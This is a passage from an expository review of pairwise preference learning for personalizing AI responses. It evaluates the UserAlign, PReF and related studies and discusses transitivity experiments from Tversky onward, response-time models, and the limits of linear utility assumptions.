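| Food, own tastes | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% | 9.1 (−0.8 to 19.0) |
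| Images, persona | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% | 8.5 (−0.3 to 17.3) |
| Images, own tastes | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 3.2 (−6.8 to 13.2) |

Most of the benefit came from asking questions at all. Picking a response after 10 or 20 random questions raised the win rate by 33 to 37 points over picking one at random, and UserAlign's choice of questions added another 3 to 11 points.

### Which differences are clear

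Only the interval for food with a persona excludes zero, and one such result out of four is weaker evidence than the same result from a single test. But UserAlign did better in all four settings, by an average of 7.9 points (interval 3.2 to 12.7). The study is good evidence that UserAlign's questions beat random ones overall, though it doesn't establish that they do so in each setting.

The evidence is weaker for people who followed their own tastes, as the users of a real system would. UserAlign's average advantage was 6.2 points for this group, with an interval of −0.9 to 13.2, and 9.7 points for the role-players. These averages are too close to show that UserAlign helps one group more than the other. If the true advantage is 3.2 points for people judging images by their own tastes, a study would need about 2,400 people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

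Pădurean and colleagues report larger gains at the end of the interview than halfway through. The advantage grew in every setting, but only by 0.1 to 3.2 points, too little to establish a trend in groups of this size.

Familiarity may also have helped UserAlign. Every question includes UserAlign's current top-ranked response, so a participant may have chosen the final response several times before comparing it with the default. People who want to be consistent, or who like what they recognize, would then favour that response. By contrast, ten random pairs from a pool of 20 show each response only once on average. Having a second participant with the same persona judge the final response would remove this effect.

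### Personal tastes or better responses?

A response can also beat the default because nearly everyone likes it better, in which case the system hasn't learned anything specific to the person. This is a particular concern for PReF's test with people.

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer answered 30 questions. Each question showed a prompt with two responses, and the volunteer could pick either one or neither. PReF chose the first 15 questions and used the answers to estimate the volunteer's weights. The remaining 15 used random prompts, each with an ordinary response from GPT-4o and a personalized revision of it. To produce the revision, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the ordinary response in many random styles and took the version that best matched the estimated weights. The volunteers did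 not know that the purpose of the questions changed halfway through.

The personalized responses had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. PReF had learned its features entirely from simulated users, so this result shows that such features can be useful for real people.

The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 test comparisons were independent. If Shenfeld and colleagues calculated it across volunteers, individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, compared with about 12 from chance alone. In their histogram of results for 25 volunteers, some preferred the personalized response almost every time, and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the features, which describe a small set of style attributes, may not include what the indifferent volunteers care about.

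No group in the study was asked random questions, so it does not show whether PReF's choice of questions helped. The study also did not compare the personalized revision with a revision made for somebody else. If most of the volunteers liked concise answers, for example, giving everyone concise answers could have achieved a similar win rate.

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on a very small scale. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, starts with a library of models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much a person cares about each measure, then blends the models in those proportions. For image captions, it estimates 21 proportions.

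One of the researchers chose between captions in two roles. The first was choosing captions for a picture book, which called for short sentences a six-year-old could read. The second was editing a photography magazine, which called for vivid, polished prose. The method built one model from 100 choices in the first role and another from 89 in the second. The researcher then judged captions for new images without knowing which model had written them.

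| Role of the judge | Preferred the picture-book model | Preferred the magazine model | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture book | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| Magazine editor | 3 | 93 | 4 |

The reversal shows that the choices contained information about the role and that the blended models reflected it. A model that was better overall would have won in both roles.

Both models also beat an equal blend of the whole library. The magazine model won 84 comparisons and lost 7, while the picture-book model won 44 and lost 8. The picture-book model's published win rate of 84.6% leaves out 48 ties. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the rate to 68%.

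The conditions were favourable, since the two roles are easy to tell apart and the researcher knew the hypothesis. The choices used to build the models also came only from pairs on which a language model had already given a clear verdict, so they were probably easier. Shen and colleagues describe the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility, not a validation across users.

### Correcting for missing features

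PReF's indifferent volunteers may have cared about something that its features left out. A system with enough answers can correct for missing features by giving each option a parameter of its own. The utility of option i is then

θ·φ_i + ζ_i,

where ζ_i is the correction for that option.

*Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on photographs of actors. Annotators had already judged which of two people looked older. Removing grayscale and low-resolution images left 6,072 photographs and 110,349 comparisons, with no pair repeated. A face-recognition network supplied 75 features for each photograph. The judgments concern apparent age and come from many annotators, so the experiment tests the methods on human answers but does not identify any one person's preferences.

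Their rule for choosing questions, GURO, asks about the pair with the largest value of

μ′(z·θ̂) × √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

which is approximately the standard error of the predicted probability of a yes. In the meal example, the rule would in the long run spend about 85% of its questions on wings against stew, whereas PReF's rule, which leaves out the slope, favours curry against chicken. GURO's choice makes sense when the goal is an ordering, because the system needs to know only whether each probability is above or below 50%. For the photographs, the researchers used a Bayesian version that estimates the same uncertainty from random draws of θ.

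The experiments compared a model with features only, a hybrid model with features and corrections, and TrueSkill, a rating system that ignores features. Each method could use up to 50,000 comparisons. The model with features only quickly found a rough order, but then its error stopped falling. TrueSkill improved more slowly but did not stop. The hybrid model improved quickly at first and did not level off.

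The rule for choosing questions made a modest difference to the features-only model but a large difference to the hybrid model. A likely reason is that many different sets of questions are enough to estimate 75 weights, while estimating 6,072 separate corrections requires spreading the questions carefully.

In a second test, Bergström and colleagues began with 3,000 photographs and added the other 3,072 after 10,000 comparisons. The features-only model's error barely rose, because its weights applied to the new photographs too. TrueSkill's error rose sharply, because it had no information about them. The hybrid model's error rose moderately, because it could place the new photographs roughly by their features but had no corrections for them yet.

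The methods could select only pairs that annotators had already compared, which were 0.6% of all possible pairs. This may have hidden some of the benefit of choosing questions well. The researchers also had no independent record of the correct order, so they ranked each photograph by the share of its comparisons in which annotators judged the person pictured to be older. This ranking was based on the same 110,349 answers that the methods drew on. By the end of a run, a method had used 45% of the answers that defined the ranking it was tested against. Bergström and colleagues say future work should test the methods on people who answer the questions live.

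### A good option without the preference vector

Each participant in UserAlign's food test gave ten answers, but the preference vector has 64 weights. Ten comparison vectors span at most ten dimensions, so θ can change in at least 54 independent directions without affecting the probability of any answer. In the image test, 20 answers leave at least 492 of 512 directions undetermined. Even unlimited questions about the same pool of food responses would leave at least 45 directions undetermined, because the differences between 20 responses span at most 19 dimensions.

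These 45 directions do not matter for choosing from the pool, because they have no effect on the utility differences within it. In principle, five yes/no answers are enough to identify one of 20 responses, whereas finding the sign of each of 64 weights can take 64 answers. Beating the default is easier than finding the favourite. On average, people who followed their own tastes preferred 43.8% of the food responses to the default. At that rate, about nine of the 20 responses would count as a success for a typical participant. As in the simulations, a high win rate therefore does not show that UserAlign found the favourite.

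Estimating the weights accurately takes many more answers. If comparison vectors have length at most 1, each answer adds at most ¼ to the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Under the normal approximation, an estimate of d weights with a typical standard error of s therefore needs at least

4d/s²

answers. A standard error of 0.5 takes at least 128 answers with 8 features and 1,024 with 64. PReF used 8 features for its volunteers, so after 15 answers the typical standard error would be at least 1.5. If a volunteer's preference vector has length 3, the typical size of a weight is only about 1.1. PReF's penalty on long vectors reduces the random error, but it does so by pulling the estimate towards zero.

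PReF's test still gives more information about the preference vector than UserAlign's does, because UserAlign only has to pick a response from the pool it asked about, while PReF has to apply its estimate to prompts the volunteer has not seen. Its success on new prompts suggests the estimated weights pointed in roughly the right direction for at least some people. The two studies used different tasks, participants and default responses, so PReF's lower win rate does not mean it is a worse method.

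Nobody knows the participants' true preference vectors, so no study could measure how far an estimate was from θ*. The researchers could only check later choices, which leave much of θ* undetermined. For example, a win rate gives no information about the length of θ*, because length does not affect the ranking. In the UserAlign study, each participant judged the final response only once, so a win rate of 90% could mean that nine people in ten always prefer that response, or that everyone prefers it nine times in ten.

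### Interviews of fixed length

None of these studies tested a stopping rule with people. When Pădurean and colleagues run UserAlign for a fixed number of questions, it continues past its normal stopping point by comparing the favourite with random responses. The results therefore do not show how many questions people would have answered before the rule ended the interview, or how often it would have stopped at the wrong response.

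Testing the error rate would require a different design, in which the system stops by its own rule and the participant then compares the recommended response with each of the other 19, preferably more than once. If the error rate were 5%, about six of 120 participants would prefer another response.

The version of UserAlign with a proven guarantee would be impractical even with this design. With 64 features, it needs at least about 440 answers before it can discard its first vector. Participants took about 25 seconds per comparison, including instructions, so 440 answers would take them about three hours.

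## Whether human choices fit the model

High win rates do not show that the choice model is right. To test the model, researchers need the same person to answer the same questions many times, as psychologists have done with gambles.

### Transitivity

If a person has a utility for every option, their preferences are transitive, so if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Because answers vary, a test needs a version of this condition for probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity says that someone who picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each also picks A over C at least half the time. As Bergström and colleagues note, the linear logistic model implies the stronger condition that such a person picks A over C at least as often as they pick either A over B or B over C.

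In 1969, Amos Tversky looked for people who violate even the weak condition. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell in equal steps. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart, which would produce a cycle. He pretested 18 students, kept the eight whose answers showed this pattern, and asked each about all ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. He reported significant violations for five of the eight. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in his statistical test and found a significant violation for only one.

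*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) raises the more basic objection that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. In its example, an adviser always meets her student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the places differently each day. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

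Their mixture model allows a person's ranking to change from moment to moment, as long as each ranking is transitive. It implies that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. For up to five options, inequalities of this form are equivalent to the model.

Six of Tversky's eight participants gave answers that broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly. Among 107 data sets that pool answers across people, Regenwetter and colleagues found four significant violations, about as many as expected by chance. They also tested 18 students, without preselecting them, on three sets of gambles with 20 answers per pair. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the sets. Their test detected 77% of simulated violations, but they drew these at random from all possible choice probabilities,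 so it may miss milder violations more often.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues, and reached a different conclusion. They fitted models in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time, which can produce cycles. Models that violate weak stochastic transitivity fitted best for almost 30% of the 116 participants and had strong Bayesian support for 35%. In the three studies that did not preselect participants, such models fitted best for 24 of 77 people (31%). The conclusions differ partly because 20 answers per pair are often too few to show whether someone's preferences are transitive. For four of Tversky's eight participants, goodness-of-fit tests accept both a transitive and an intransitive model.

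The disagreement about those participants matters little for a logistic bandit, because a person can fit the mixture model and still violate the Bradley–Terry model. Of the four people in the table, the second is another of Regenwetter and colleagues' examples, and the third is invented.

| Person | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings | A over C predicted from the other two pairs |
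|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with three buildings | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fits | 80% |
| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | holds | fails | 98.8% |
| Invented person | 70% | 70% | 70% | holds | fits | 84% |
| Diner (curry, wings, roast chicken) | 82% | 82% | 95.3% | holds | fits | 95.3% |

Only the diner fits the Bradley–Terry model. If a system queries the adviser about all three pairs equally often, the fitted utilities are equal, and more answers only reduce the uncertainty in those estimates.

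The guarantee of finding the best option doesn't apply to someone with a cycle among their top options, because that person has no best option. The 31% estimate is probably too high for ordinary questions, since Tversky designed these gambles to produce cycles. A cycle also does little harm when the person likes all the options in it about equally.

### Other options and earlier questions

Some well-known effects appear when people choose among three or more options. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, allows neither effect because it keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is available.

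For example, suppose the diner picks wings over curry 18% of the time. If the menu adds a second, almost identical curry, Plackett–Luce predicts that the wings' share falls to 10%. But if the diner treats the two curries as the same dish, their share should stay at 18%. Guarantees based on rankings or on choices from long menus can therefore fail when a pool contains near-duplicates.

Although each question shows only two options, the person may still remember options from earlier questions. To guard against this, Regenwetter and colleagues put unrelated gambles between the test questions, never repeated a pair within five questions from the same set, and randomized which gamble appeared on which side. UserAlign does almost the opposite by including its current favourite in every question.

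Suppose seeing a poor chicken dish just before the wings makes the wings seem better by 0.5. If the system always asks in that order, it will estimate that the wings are 0.5 better than the stew, although the two are tied. After 1,000 answers the standard error is 0.06, so the confidence interval excludes the true difference of zero. Randomizing the order would reduce the bias, but an adaptive method chooses the order itself. Every adaptive confidence set may lose its coverage under such effects, because the proofs assume they don't occur.

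### The shape of the noise

The tests of transitivity provide little evidence about whether errors become rarer at the rate the logistic curve predicts, because Gaussian noise and many other kinds of noise also imply weak stochastic transitivity. Testing the curve requires a separate measure of utility or repeated answers to pairs with a wide range of utility differences.

A system could also estimate how informative its questions are, without knowing θ*, by repeating some of them and measuring how often the answers change. If a person picks the first option with probability p, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In the logistic model, this is twice the slope of the curve, and therefore twice the Fisher information about the utility difference. The reversal rate is 50% for a tie and 9% for a difference of 3. Remembering the first answer would make the rate too low,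 so the repeats need other questions between them.

Human error rates can be high. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Sopher and Gigliotti attributed apparent preference cycles in a 1993 study to random mistakes, but had to assume error rates above 25% for some choices. A 25% error rate corresponds to a utility difference of 1.1 and a reversal rate of 37.5%. At differences this small, the logistic curve is steep, so κ is not a serious problem.

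At the other extreme, people make careless mistakes even when their preference is clear. If someone presses the wrong button 1% of the time, their estimated utility difference cannot settle above log 99, about 4.6, even if the true difference is 10. The flattest part of the curve, where κ reaches 22,000, may therefore rarely describe real answers. But the fit also shrinks strong preferences relative to weak ones. Like the wrong noise distributions described earlier, this can reverse the order of two options that differ in several features.

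Datasets of human preferences between language-model responses usually contain answers from many annotators, which makes the noise harder to interpret. If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, they might share the same tastes and each pick the better response 82% of the time, or they might each answer with perfect consistency but prefer different responses in 30% of the pairs. The Bradley–Terry model with one shared θ* can fit the first case, but in the second it averages two people's preferences. Only asking each annotator about the same pairs again would distinguish the two cases.

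### What a quick answer adds

A person who strongly prefers one option usually decides quickly. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses response times to learn from questions whose answers are almost certain. It uses a simple form of psychology's drift-diffusion model, which predicts both the choice and how long it takes. Evidence drifts at a rate u, the utility difference between the options, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at a or −a. The barrier it reaches determines the choice. The probability of choosing the first option is μ(2au), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

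If c is 1 when the person picks the first option and −1 when they pick the second, and t is the decision time, then

u/a = (mean of c) / (mean of t).

This gives a finite estimate even if the person always picks the same option. If the diner chooses curry over roast chicken 20 times in a row, the estimated difference would typically be about 3.3, close to the true value of 3. The paper computes the ratio for each pair and then estimates the preference vector by ordinary linear regression.

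In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) derive the large-sample error of a related estimator. From their formula, one can calculate how much an answer reveals about a utility difference, relative to a choice between two tied options. The table gives utility differences in the logistic units used so far and all other numbers relative to a tie.

| Utility difference | Mean decision time | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time |
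|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.027 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.00018 | 0.20 |

When the difference is 10, adding the decision time makes an answer about 1,100 times as informative. Raising the difference to 12 would shorten the mean decision time by a sixth, and with about 30 answers that change would be twice its standard error. Detecting it as reliably from choices alone would take tens of thousands of answers. The gain is modest when preferences are weaker. After 20 answers to each of the diner's two questions, adding decision times would reduce the standard error of the curry's lead over the wings from 0.57 to 0.36.

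The second and fourth columns are identical, so in this model every question provides the same amount of information per second of decision time. Near-ties lose their advantage because people take longer to decide them. They may still be the better choice if people spend most of their time reading the options, which the model counts separately from decision time.

The regression method needs several answers to each pair to compute a mean time. In large datasets most pairs appear only once, so Sawarni and colleagues predict the mean time from the features instead. An error in that prediction would normally carry over into the estimated utilities. They avoid this by starting from a rough estimate r₀ of the utility difference and minimizing the average of

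(c − (t − t̂)r₀ − r t̂)²,

where t̂ is the predicted mean time and r is the new estimate. The middle term cancels the main effect of errors in t̂ and r₀, leaving only effects of the order of their squares and products. The error of the resulting estimate grows polynomially with the length of θ*, whereas the error from choices alone grows exponentially.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of decision making. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers models that adapt to new people from examples in the prompt, without retraining. It proves that yes/no answers alone are not enough for such models to adapt to every unseen preference vector, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

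#### Gains on human datasets

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* tests its method on three datasets of human choices. In one, 42 people answered between 60 and 200 questions about gambles over foods. In another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times. For each person, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model and then used it to simulate new answers and decision times. Each method had a limited number of seconds to find the best option.

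On all three datasets, the method found the best option more often when it used response times as well as choices than when it used choices alone. Focusing on near-ties did worse than either, partly because those questions took up more of the available time. Subtracting the time a person needs to take in the question, which averaged 0.75 seconds for the food gambles, made little difference.

The simulated answers follow the fitted model exactly, so these results show how much response times would help if people followed it too, but do not test whether they do. The benefit may also be smaller for text, where most of the response time probably goes into reading. Reading time varies with length, and a person may answer slowly because they are distracted rather than because the choice is difficult.

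### Stability

The mixture model preserves transitivity by allowing preferences to change between answers. The adviser's choices make sense if you know where she is teaching, but a system that doesn't know this has to treat her changing rankings as noise. For someone like her, θ* is at best an average over situations. Adding the situation as a feature would help only if the system could observe it.

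A more radical view is that people partly construct their preferences while answering. One piece of evidence is preference reversal, in which people choose the safer of two gambles but name a higher selling price for the riskier one. Ranyard and colleagues mention evidence that people tend to rely on the most prominent attribute when they compare options with several attributes. A preference vector learned from choices may therefore give that attribute too much weight, and so poorly predict what the person would pay for an option or how much they would enjoy it.

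Preferences may be more stable in short, concrete tasks, which is why Pădurean and colleagues limit UserAlign to them. The experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues gives this some support. They divided each student's answers into 20 rounds of all ten pairs and counted how many triples of gambles formed a cycle within a round. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Their published counts average about 11% for the two sets of cash gambles, but under 3% for gambles with prizes such as sandwiches, film rentals and books.

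This comparison has two weaknesses. The students ranked the prizes before the experiment, which may have settled their preferences. They may also have cared more about the differences between sandwiches and books than about those between similar amounts of money, and larger utility differences produce fewer cycles even with the same noise.

Any guarantee that the estimate converges to a single vector may fail if the person's preferences change during the interview, and the problem gets worse as the interview gets longer. Preferences have little time to change over ten questions in one sitting. The tens of thousands of questions that RAGE-GLM needs would take weeks, and the person's preferences might have changed by then.

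### Linear utility

Tversky's gambles also test linear utility directly. The probabilities and prizes both change in equal steps, so the comparison vector for gambles four steps apart is four times the vector for neighbours. If utility is linear in these two features, someone who prefers the larger prize between neighbours must prefer it four times as strongly in the extreme pair. But Tversky selected students who mostly chose the larger prize between neighbours and the better odds in the extreme pair.

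Eight of the 18 students met this criterion in the pretest. Each pair appeared only three times, so some could have met it by chance. A person who follows the linear logistic model has at most about a 17% probability of meeting it. If all 18 students followed the model, about three at most would be expected to meet the criterion, and eight or more would do so in at most about one in 200 experiments. Linear utility therefore fails for some people, at least in this small group.

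Ranyard and colleagues' best-supported model explains how this can happen. Like linear utility, it adds up the differences between two gambles, but it need not weight them in proportion to their size. If small differences in probability count for almost nothing and large ones count heavily, the preference reverses as the gambles move further apart. Adding features such as the square of the probability can make utility nonlinear in probability, but it cannot reproduce a complete cycle of preferences, because any set of features still gives each gamble a single utility.

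Conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people choose between products with several attributes, usually assumes the same additive utility. A simple test of additivity is to give both options the same value of one attribute and see whether changing that value changes the preference between them. If utility is additive, the odds of choosing a hot dish over a mild one should be the same when both contain lentils as when both contain chicken.

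The datasets in the response-time study do not test whether a linear model fits people's choices. For the food gambles, the researchers included squares and products of the ratings as features from the start. For the snacks, they gave each one its own feature, so a linear model can represent any utilities. Bergström and colleagues' photographs are more informative, because the features-only model stopped improving while the hybrid model kept improving. This suggests that the features missed something that affected people's judgments.

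When linear utility fails in this way, the system is no longer guaranteed to find the best option, though this can matter little if it needs only a good one.
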